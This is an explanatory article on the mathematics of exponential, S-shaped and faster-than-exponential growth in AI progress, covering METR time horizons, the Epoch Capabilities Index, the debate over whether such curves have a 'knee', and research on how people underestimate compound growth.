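# Exponential trends in AI: the shape of progress, and why people misjudge it

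## What do exponential, S-shaped and faster-than-exponential growth look like?

For more than a decade, the resources behind artificial intelligence (AI) have grown by roughly constant multiples each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs, in which a model learns from data, has grown about fourfold a year. Investment in the hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Measures of what AI models can do have also climbed quickly. Growth by the same multiple each period is called exponential. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about whether AI will continue to grow this way. Their disagreement is largely about the shape of the curve, and curves of different shapes can look alike for years before they diverge.

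### Adding and multiplying

Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour, and that this length then grows. The table shows four paths this growth could take, in rounded hours.

| Path | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 7 hours more each year | 1 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Logistic: same early rate as the exponential path, ceiling of 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 32 | 57 |
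| Exponential: doubles every 4 months | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Superexponential: first doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less time than the last | 1 | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. Its formula is x(t) = x₀ + at, where x₀ is the starting value, a is the amount added each year and t is the time in years. Each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is 7 hours a year, going from 1 hour to 2 takes under two months, and going from 8 to 16 takes nearly fourteen months.

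Exponential growth has a constant doubling time T, and its formula is x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T). If T is 4 months, the quantity doubles three times a year, so it grows eightfold each year. Many texts write the same curve as x₀ × e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r. After one year, the linear and exponential paths in the table are both at 8 hours, but two years later the exponential path is more than twenty times as high as the linear one.

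On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the linear path is a straight line. The exponential path looks almost flat and then rises steeply, but rescaling the axes moves the point where it seems to turn upwards (the visual knee). On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the marks for 1, 8, 64 and 512 hours are evenly spaced. On this axis the exponential path becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate, and the linear path becomes a curve that gradually flattens.

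People who study growth prefer the logarithmic axis because a change in the growth rate appears on it as a bend in the line. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, uses one to point out a steeper stretch of AI progress from 2024 that is much harder to see on an ordinary axis. Growth rates are also easy to combine on a logarithmic axis, because when quantities are multiplied, their slopes add. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

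### Levelling off and speeding up

Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, slows, and approaches a ceiling. It is the standard formula for an S-curve, also called a sigmoid:

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀) × e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling and r is the rate at which the quantity x would grow without one. The actual growth rate is r × (1 − x/K), so it falls as x approaches K. In the table, K is 64 hours and r matches a doubling time of 4 months. After one year the logistic path has reached 7.2 hours and the exponential 8, a gap that any noisy measurement would hide. Just before the end of the second year, the logistic path passes 32 hours, half the ceiling. This is the inflection point, where growth per period stops rising and starts falling. After that, the quantity never quite doubles again.

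S-shaped growth looks like an S on an ordinary axis but not on a logarithmic one, where the line starts almost straight and gradually flattens. Its slope falls from the very beginning, though too slowly to notice at first.

Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. On an ordinary axis it looks much like an exponential, only steeper, but on a logarithmic axis it curves upwards. The last row of the table is an example. The first doubling takes 4 months, the next 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

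4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

On this path, the first ten doublings take 26 months and the first twenty take 35. The infinitely many doublings after that all fit into the next five months. If every doubling took 4 months, there would be exactly ten in 40 months, reaching 1,024 hours.

A curve whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date is hyperbolic. One way to write it is x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/t*)^k, where t* is that date and k sets how sharply the curve climbs. The path with 10% shorter doublings is of this type, with t* at 40 months and k at about 6.6. Its doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before t*. In the mechanism Genewein and colleagues describe, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, as it might if better AI systems sped up the research that produces better AI systems.

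Some superexponential growth is not hyperbolic. If successive doublings took 4 months, 4/2 months, 4/3 months, 4/4 months and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total time, 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), would grow without limit, so the curve would never reach infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity follows a hyperbola all the way to infinity either. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to pull the growth rate down well before t*, which would make the whole curve an S-curve with a very steep middle.

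### The time horizon

Computing power and money have natural units, but capability does not. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

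The researchers began with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster takes 8 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to multiples. The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours, for example, is 2 hours. The researchers estimated any missing human times.

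Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it run commands and use tools, and an automatic scorer marked the result as a success or a failure. For every model Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of success against task length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon should succeed about 20% of the time on tasks five times as long as that horizon.

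The function σ has the same S-shape as the logistic growth curve, but here it is plotted against task length and describes one model at one moment. Its shape therefore doesn't limit how far the horizon can rise from one model to the next.

Kwa and colleagues found the growth trend in a separate step, by plotting each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its o3 in 2025, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or nearly twelve doublings. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians who propose different estimates of the horizons, point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that release dates play no part in estimating them. The exponential pattern is therefore a finding about the models rather than something the method forces on the data.

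The name of the measure misleads many readers. The two hours in a 2-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who already knows the project. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

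METR has had to add longer tasks to its test as models improved. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take 8 hours or longer, from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

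### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers compare AI models on standard tests called benchmarks, but each benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and later models all score near 100%, so nobody can tell the better model from the worse in either case. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, A and C can be compared through B even though they never took the same test.

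The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the way examiners compare pupils who took different papers. Each model m gets one capability number, C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The same gain in capability, from 140 to 150, should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

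A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Epoch AI's *Overview* now counts 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others.

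As with the time horizon, the fit uses no release dates, and it also uses no figures for computing power. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the best models against their release dates, capability on this index rose by a roughly constant amount each year, which gives a roughly straight line on an ordinary axis.

### Why a straight line and an exponential can agree

AI progress can rise in a straight line on the ECI and exponentially on another chart without the two conflicting, because the ECI behaves like a logarithmic scale. The decibel scale for sound is similar. Each extra 10 decibels means ten times the power, so a noise that gains 10 decibels a minute grows linearly in decibels and exponentially in power.

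Ho and colleagues checked the link directly by fitting a line between their capability numbers, on the original unscaled version of the index, and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The line accounted for about 85% of the variation, and it gives

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, and adding about 0.19 doubles it. The frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year and doubles it about every 4 months. For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, the formula gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes, compared with METR's January 2026 figure of 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, it gives about 3 hours, compared with METR's figure of a little over 3½ hours.

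Epoch AI's *FAQ* equates a gain of roughly 5 points on the published ECI scale with one doubling of the horizon, as of the index's launch. This relationship is empirical and could change as tasks get longer. While it holds, a steeper ECI line means a shorter doubling time, and a flat line means the horizon has stopped growing.

### The dispute

Some people expect steady exponential growth, which would keep the same slope on a logarithmic axis. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because it has seen no evidence of slowing. Others expect a plateau, in which data, money, energy or ideas run short and the growth rate falls to near zero and stays there. The growth so far would then have been the lower part of an S-curve. A third group expects acceleration, with each doubling coming sooner than the last as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI.

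## Does an exponential curve have a knee?

People who expect AI progress to take off sometimes describe it as a curve about to reach its "knee", where slow growth turns into fast growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this claim about technology in general in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and wrote that growth after it "turns explosive and profoundly transformative". He thought the capacity of information technology and the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones were both beginning to reach that stage.

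Kurzweil illustrated the idea with a story. A lake owner watches lily pads that double in number every few days. He goes on holiday while they cover less than 1% of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings are enough, because they multiply the pads 128-fold.

The story describes exponential growth correctly, but critics objected that an exponential curve has no knee. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) drew the same exponential at four vertical scales. The curve seemed to turn upwards around time 70 on the first chart and around time 7 on the last.

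### Why no point on the curve is special

Modis's charts illustrate a general fact, which takes one line of algebra to prove. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T months, multiplying it by a constant c gives

c × x₀ × 2^(t/T) = x₀ × 2^((t + T × log₂ c)/T).

The right-hand side is the original curve moved T × log₂ c months earlier, so stretching an exponential upwards gives the same curve as sliding it to the left.

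A rule that locates a knee from the shape of an exponential curve alone can't be finding a real event, because the knee's date would depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a time horizon doubles every 4 months, and we measure it in minutes instead of hours. Every value becomes 60 times larger, which is the same as sliding the curve 4 × log₂ 60 months, or almost two years, to the left. The rule would then place the knee almost two years earlier, although only the unit has changed.

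*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) makes the same point with a logarithmic axis. On that axis, an exponential curve is a straight line, which has no corner, and changing the unit only moves the line up or down.

### Where the eye sees a knee

People looking at an exponential on an ordinary axis do see it turn upwards, and simple calculus gives a good idea of where. Curvature measures how sharply a line on a page turns. If t and y are distances on the page and y = A × e^(kt), the slope of the drawn line is s = ky, and the curvature is

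ks / (1 + s²)^(3/2).

This is small where the line is almost flat or almost vertical. Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives 1 + s² = 3s², so the curve turns most sharply where s = 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is an angle of about 35 degrees. Viewers may not all pick this point, but it is a reasonable stand-in for the visual knee.

The date of that point depends on the chart. Suppose a square chart covers n doublings, with a vertical axis that starts at zero and ends at the latest value. The drawn slope at any point is then n × ln 2 times the curve's height, measured as a fraction of the chart's height. The slope reaches 1/√2 when the curve is about 1/n of the way up, which puts the point roughly log₂ n doublings before the right-hand edge.

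For a series that doubles every 4 months, a chart of the last 6 years covers 18 doublings. The visual knee is 5.7% of the way up the chart, 4.1 doublings or 1.4 years before the right edge. On a chart drawn in October 2026, growth seems to take off in about May 2025. On one drawn in October 2020, it would have seemed to take off in May 2019, and if the trend holds, on one drawn in 2032 it will seem to take off in 2031. Extending the chart to 12 years moves the knee one doubling, or 4 months, further back from the edge, and so does making the chart twice as tall. A square chart that covers less than about one doubling has no visual knee, because the line never gets steep enough.

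Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, described this illusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay first published in 2006 on his blog The Technium. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the progress of his day in 1800, the curve would have looked nearly vertical at 1800. The essay also reproduces charts by Philip Winston, who drew an exponential curve that looks almost vertical at its end, then extended it ten years at a time. With each extension, the stretch that had looked vertical sank towards the flat part of the curve.

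Kurzweil's dates for the knee have moved in the same way. In 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part" of the curve. Someone who always ends the chart at the present would likely make both claims, whether or not anything had changed in between.

### Does faster-than-exponential growth have one?

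Kurzweil also claimed that computing was growing faster than exponentially, which the algebra above doesn't address. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic axis, and the line curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double exponential" growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

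His explanation was that computers help engineers to design better computers, while spending on computing also rises. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N the amount spent on them. If the power of a computer is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times power, then

dW/dt = c × N × W.

With constant spending, W grows exponentially at the rate cN. If spending grows exponentially, so does that rate, and W follows a double exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil printed is slightly different, with an exponent that grows as t², but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.) He fitted this formula to the data:

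calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Even this curve has no knee. A logarithmic axis shows the exponent, and the part of the exponent that changes is an ordinary exponential, so its apparent turning point again moves with the scale of the chart. In Kurzweil's formula, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% every year and doubles every 57 years, so the acceleration has no starting date.

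The evidence for the double exponential has also weakened. Modis objected early on that Kurzweil obtained it only by dividing performance by price. If performance follows a rising S-curve and price a falling one, the ratio can resemble a double exponential for a time, but it can also grow more slowly than a plain exponential. Kurzweil maintained, in a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, that growth was still "better than exponential". His later figures suggest otherwise. His 2001 formula implies that computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but in 2024 he reported that it had grown about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book, after inflation. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on his forecasts, puts the 2023 level about a hundred times below his projection. Part of that gap may come from definitions, since the projection assumed a cheap type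 of calculation suited to neural networks from 2000 onwards. But he now gives a doubling time of sixteen months, up from one year in 2001, and in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph".

### Bends

If Kurzweil's three doubling times for the twentieth century are accurate, the trend bent upwards on a logarithmic axis each time the doubling time fell. Such a bend is a real feature of the trend, because its date doesn't depend on the chart's units or size. The speed-up in AI progress from 2024, if it holds up, is another example.

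A total can bend upward even when the growth rate of each part stays constant. For example, a country's data centres might use 64 units of power for ordinary computing, which doubles every two years, and 1 unit for AI, which doubles every six months.

| Year | Ordinary computing | AI | Total | Growth of total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 65 | |
| 2 | 128 | 16 | 144 | 2.2-fold |
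| 4 | 256 | 256 | 512 | 3.6-fold |
| 6 | 512 | 4,096 | 4,608 | 9-fold |
| 8 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 66,560 | 14.4-fold |

The power used by AI and the power used by ordinary computing each grow at a constant rate. The total's growth rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by their shares, so it climbs as AI's share rises. On a logarithmic axis, the total starts nearly straight, bends most sharply in year 4, when AI overtakes ordinary computing, and then straightens again at a steeper slope.

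An analyst who had only the total could look for a breakthrough in year 4, when there was none, or assume that the growth rate will keep rising, when it can never exceed AI's own rate of 16-fold every two years. Separate figures for the two uses would prevent both mistakes.

### Thresholds

Kurzweil (2006) answered the objection in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to Kelly. He conceded that mathematically "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but argued that growth is still explosive once it reaches levels that transform society. He gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Only a few thousand scientists took an interest when it grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three yearly doublings. Ten years later it again doubled three times, from 10 million to 80 million, and the consequences were far greater.

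This is a sensible position, but it implies that the knee is not a feature of the curve itself. The important point is a threshold that depends on conditions outside the curve. The lily pads become a crisis when they fill the lake. In a lake 128 times as large, the same pads growing at the same rate would fill it seven doublings later, so nobody could work out the date without knowing the size of the lake.

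Modis believes that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) put the point at which growth starts to have a serious effect on society between 10% and 13% of the curve's ceiling. Above 13%, an exponential overshoots the S-curve by more than 15%, so people would notice that growth was no longer exponential. Below 10%, he argued, a growing thing is like a tree seedling, still small enough for a rabbit to eat. If he is right, any trend that seems to be approaching its knee has only 7- to 10-fold growth left.

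Computing has exceeded that limit. If it was at its knee in 2005, as Kurzweil believed, Modis's rule allowed at most another 10-fold growth in computing power per dollar, which one doubling every sixteen months would have reached in less than four and a half years. By Kurzweil's count it has grown 11,200-fold. Either 2005 was not the knee or the rule is wrong, and the rule was always fragile because its lower limit rests on an analogy with seedlings. Kurzweil replied in Modis's chapter, without defending the knee, that each computing technology does follow an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off.

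Thresholds can still turn steady progress into a sudden change. Suppose an AI system needs to get 100 steps right in a row to finish a job, and its error rate halves every 4 months.

| Month | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 | 1% | 37% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 78% |

The middle column declines exponentially at a steady rate. Yet between month 4 and month 16, the system goes from failing almost every time to succeeding more than half the time. An employer who tried it at the start and end of that year would probably think something in the technology had changed. The example is simplified because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system can't correct them, though real systems often can.

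The date of the jump depends on the length of the job. Under the same assumptions, the system has a 43% chance of finishing a 10-step job at month 0. Its chance of finishing a 100-step job passes 50% after 14 months, and a 1,000-step job after 27 months. An employer with short jobs would see AI become useful more than two years before one with very long jobs, even though both use the same system.

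## How badly do people misjudge exponential growth?

People can badly misjudge where a trend will lead even when they know it is exponential. In experiments since the 1970s, most participants have underestimated the result of compound growth, sometimes by a factor of fifty or more. Researchers call this exponential growth bias.

A forecast of a growing quantity can go wrong in at least three ways. Suppose an AI system's time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 4 months, reaching 512 hours after three years. A forecaster who knows the doubling time may miscalculate and arrive at 70 hours. Another, who has only a list of past horizons, may not notice that the growth compounds and may add the same number of hours each year. A third may read the trend and calculate correctly but wrongly expect the doublings to continue. The first two errors usually make a forecast too low, while the third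 makes it too high. The experiments mainly test whether people calculate correctly.

### Extending a series of numbers

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition, showing some series as numbers and others as graphs. In one problem, where participants estimated a value for 1979, 90% of them gave less than half the value the researchers took as correct.

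Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar gave a series of the same type in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and the reader has to predict its value five years after the last. The numbers are rounded powers of e, each about 2.72 times the one before, so the best prediction is 22,026.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described people's answers with a model that has two parameters. If the true series is y = e^(bx), the quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year. People answer as if the yearly factor were

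α × e^(βb).

Here β is the share of the true growth rate that a person takes into account, and α adjusts every year's factor up or down. Someone with α = β = 1 extends the series perfectly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. Participants differed mostly in α.

For the printed series, b is 1. A person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 multiplies by e^0.2, or 1.22, each year and predicts about 400. With β = 0.04, the prediction is about 180. Both are lower than the 613 a person would get by adding the last yearly increase, 93, five more times. Raising α to 1.1 lifts the prediction of 400 to about 650, still only 3% of the correct value. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people who did better on rising series had simply chosen from a range of larger numbers and had not read the growth any more accurately.

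### Is the 1975 experiment sound?

Later researchers cited the experiment hundreds of times, and many treated it as the founding evidence for the bias. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged it "seriously flawed" and complained that its citations were still increasing. He urged researchers to check what they cite so that errors are caught early rather than repeated for decades. He also took the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers can underestimate exponential dynamics.

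A participant could easily make a prediction that low. Because of rounding, the first two numbers in the printed series, 3 and 7, differ by a factor of 2.33 instead of 2.72. Someone who compounded that factor perfectly from 148 would predict about 10,200, which is less than half the correct value. Over five years, underestimating the yearly factor by 13%, as 2.37 instead of 2.72, is enough to halve the prediction.

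More than one curve also fits the five numbers. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and reaches 4,353 on the target date, while the exponential matches them only after rounding. A participant with no reason to assume exponential growth could defend 4,353 as an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate recognising compound growth from calculating it, and its 90% figure is a poor measure of either.

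The typical answer was still far too low. With β at 0.2 and α at 1, the model gives less than a tenth of the polynomial's value, and less than a straight line through the last two numbers would give. Neither rounding nor a different choice of curve explains that. People do underestimate such series, but by how much depends on what counts as the correct answer. Experiments in which people are told the growth rate are better evidence, because the correct answer is much less disputable.

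### Falling series

Timmers and Wagenaar tried to help people judge exponential growth by presenting it as a decline. Population growth, for example, can be expressed as a fall in the land available per person, and inflation as a fall in the petrol that one dollar buys. They showed 21 falling series to 35 students at Utrecht, gave them 30 seconds for each, and told them to use intuition instead of formal rules.

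One group predicted each value five years ahead, and the best quarter of them matched the correct answers. For falling numbers, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times its level for rising numbers. If a series rises by a factor of 1.65 a year (b = 0.5), a person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 gives an answer 7.4 times too low. If it falls by the same factor, someone with typical values from the 1977 experiment (β = 0.65, α = 0.92) gives an answer only 1.6 times too high. Timmers and Wagenaar thought falling series were easier because they start with the large numbers and can't go below zero, so people's estimates begin in the right range.

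The other group, which estimated when each series would fall to a given level, did even better. Even weaker participants, at the third quartile, gave dates between 1980 and 1982. But the correct date was 1980 in all 21 problems, so a participant who settled on "about five years" would have scored well without considering how fast each series was falling.

In a second experiment, 27 students looked at 72 graphs, each with a rising and a falling curve, and judged which curve would reach the edge of the chart first. One curve started slowly and sped up, as exponential growth does, and the other started fast and slowed down, as exponential decline does. The slowing curve fell in half of the graphs and rose in the other half, which were mirror images of the first. The two curves would always reach the edge at the same time, but the students chose the one that started fast in 67% of their answers.

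Giving people a longer history didn't help. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, concluded from the earlier experiments that people's errors come from misestimating the growth factor. Once people have a factor, they seem to apply it consistently.

Other psychologists doubted that people perceive an exponential at all. G. V. Jones proposed that they fit a simple polynomial, such as a straight line or a quadratic. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the view that people see the growth as exponential but misjudge its parameters, though he conceded that the mental process was unclear. Timmers and Wagenaar thought their falling series refuted Jones, because a polynomial would fall too fast and people's predictions fell too slowly. Their argument works against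 a straight line, since repeating the last step of the series 2,981, 1,097, 403 takes it below zero within a year. But a quadratic through the same three numbers turns back up to 899, so the argument doesn't work against every polynomial. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether people fail to notice compounding or notice it and underestimate it.

### Savings and debt

Stango and Zinman (2009) brought the bias into economics. They measured it indirectly, using a question about interest rates in two American household surveys, from 1977 and 1983. Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, held less of their portfolios in shares, saved less and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different, which also fitted the researchers' model. In a later paper, Stango and Zinman found that the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar interest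 rates when regulators enforced a law requiring lenders to disclose the annual rate. This suggests that some lenders had been charging biased borrowers more.

But a single survey question is a weak measure. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that nobody paid the respondents for accuracy, that the answer depends on what people believe about typical interest rates, and that working it out takes several steps of arithmetic. They designed a direct ten-question test and gave it to a representative sample of Americans.

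Their formula imagines that part of the interest goes into an account that compounds and the rest into one that doesn't. At a constant interest rate i, a person with accuracy α believes that one dollar grows over T periods to

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T.

(This α is not the one in Wagenaar and Sagaria's model.) A person with α = 1 judges the growth correctly, and one with α = 0 ignores compounding altogether. The table applies the formula to $1,000 saved at 7% a year and to the time horizon that doubles every 4 months.

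| Accuracy | $1,000 after 30 years at 7% | 1-hour horizon after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | $3,100 | 10 hours |
| α = 0.6 | $4,276 | 72 hours |
| α = 1 | $7,612 | 512 hours |

Levy and Tasoff estimated that about a third of the population is fully biased, with α = 0. The median α was 0.6, and 96% of participants had an α below 1. Levy and Tasoff warn that individual estimates of α contain considerable measurement error, so the 96% figure is less certain than the general pattern.

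The time-horizon column is only an illustration, because Levy and Tasoff tested interest rates, not technology. In the formula, the error also depends on the length of the periods a person thinks in. If the person with α = 0.6 thinks in three yearly steps of eightfold growth instead of nine doublings, the predicted horizon rises from 72 hours to 149, because there are fewer steps at which to neglect compounding.

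Levy and Tasoff paid participants for accuracy and tested them online, where they could use any tool or ask anyone for help. Most still underestimated the growth. This answers two common objections to laboratory results, that participants don't try and that people with money at stake would use a calculator.

Levy and Tasoff's results also count against the older model. With β = 0.2 and α = 1, Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula predicts that a person will expect $100 at 10% interest to be worth $101.92 after a year, but three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample got such one-period questions exactly right. The models also differ on falling values. Someone who ignores compounding thinks that an asset losing 10% a year keeps 50% of its value after five years, when it actually keeps 59%. Levy and Tasoff found this error in their data, but in the 1977 experiment, predictions for most of the falling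 series were too high. A likely reason is that Levy and Tasoff stated the rate, while the Utrecht students had to work it out from the numbers.

Levy and Tasoff found that full accuracy was associated with 55–90% more accumulated savings than full bias, after controlling for income, education and age. This is a correlation, and people may learn about compound interest by saving more. The bias also can't explain every mistake about money. On questions about regular contributions to an account, a third of the answers were lower than the total contributed, which is an error in addition rather than compounding.

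### COVID-19 and doubling times

In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast surveyed people online about how the coronavirus might spread. Most respondents vastly underestimated the rate of increase, according to a BBC Future article quoted by C-SEB, a behavioural research centre in Cologne.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports an experiment conducted on 25 and 26 March 2020 with 227 non-STEM students at Swiss universities. The students imagined a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, the number 30 days later. Schonger and Sele randomly gave each student either the daily growth rate or the doubling time, with almost identical growth in both cases.

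| What the students heard | Correct number | Median answer | Doublings in the correct number | Doublings in the median answer | Answers too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 10 | 3.9 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 10 | 8.0 | 67% |

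The question stated the growth here, so students didn't have to detect it. The median answer from those told "26% a day" was still 67 times too low. Misreading a series therefore can't fully explain the bias, whatever part it played in the experiments of the 1970s.

Doubling times cut the error at the faster rate from 67-fold to about fourfold, possibly because students could count doublings. The median guess at that rate, 256,000, is exactly eight doublings of 1,000, so the median student may have rounded 974 up to 1,000 and stopped two doublings short. The median at the slower rate, 15,000, is close to four doublings, and 30 days contain 3.75. If students were counting like this, the doubling time helped by replacing a hard calculation with an easy one, not by improving their intuition about growth. Counting in whole doublings would also explain why many students in this group guessed too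 high at the slower rate.

Schonger and Sele then asked how many infections the country would avoid if it cut the growth rate from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000. Among students who were given growth rates, the median answer was 8,600, and 94% of answers were too low. Among those given doubling times, the median was 82,000, and 87% were too low.

People underestimated the effect of slowing growth by more than their underestimates of growth would explain. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, looked at students who were asked about the effect of slowing growth before they estimated fast and slow growth separately. Among those who heard growth rates, 66% gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two later estimates, as did 76% of those who heard doubling times.

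The same difficulty arises whenever a growth rate changes, including in AI trends. If a doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, growth over three years rises from 35-fold to 512-fold. Someone who thinks of this change as "a bit less than twice as fast" would miss most of the difference.

### Do people know that they get it wrong?

At the end of the experiment, 83% of the Swiss students given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought that most other participants had answered too low. Knowing about the bias did not stop them from answering too low themselves, although they might have done worse without that month's news coverage of exponential growth.

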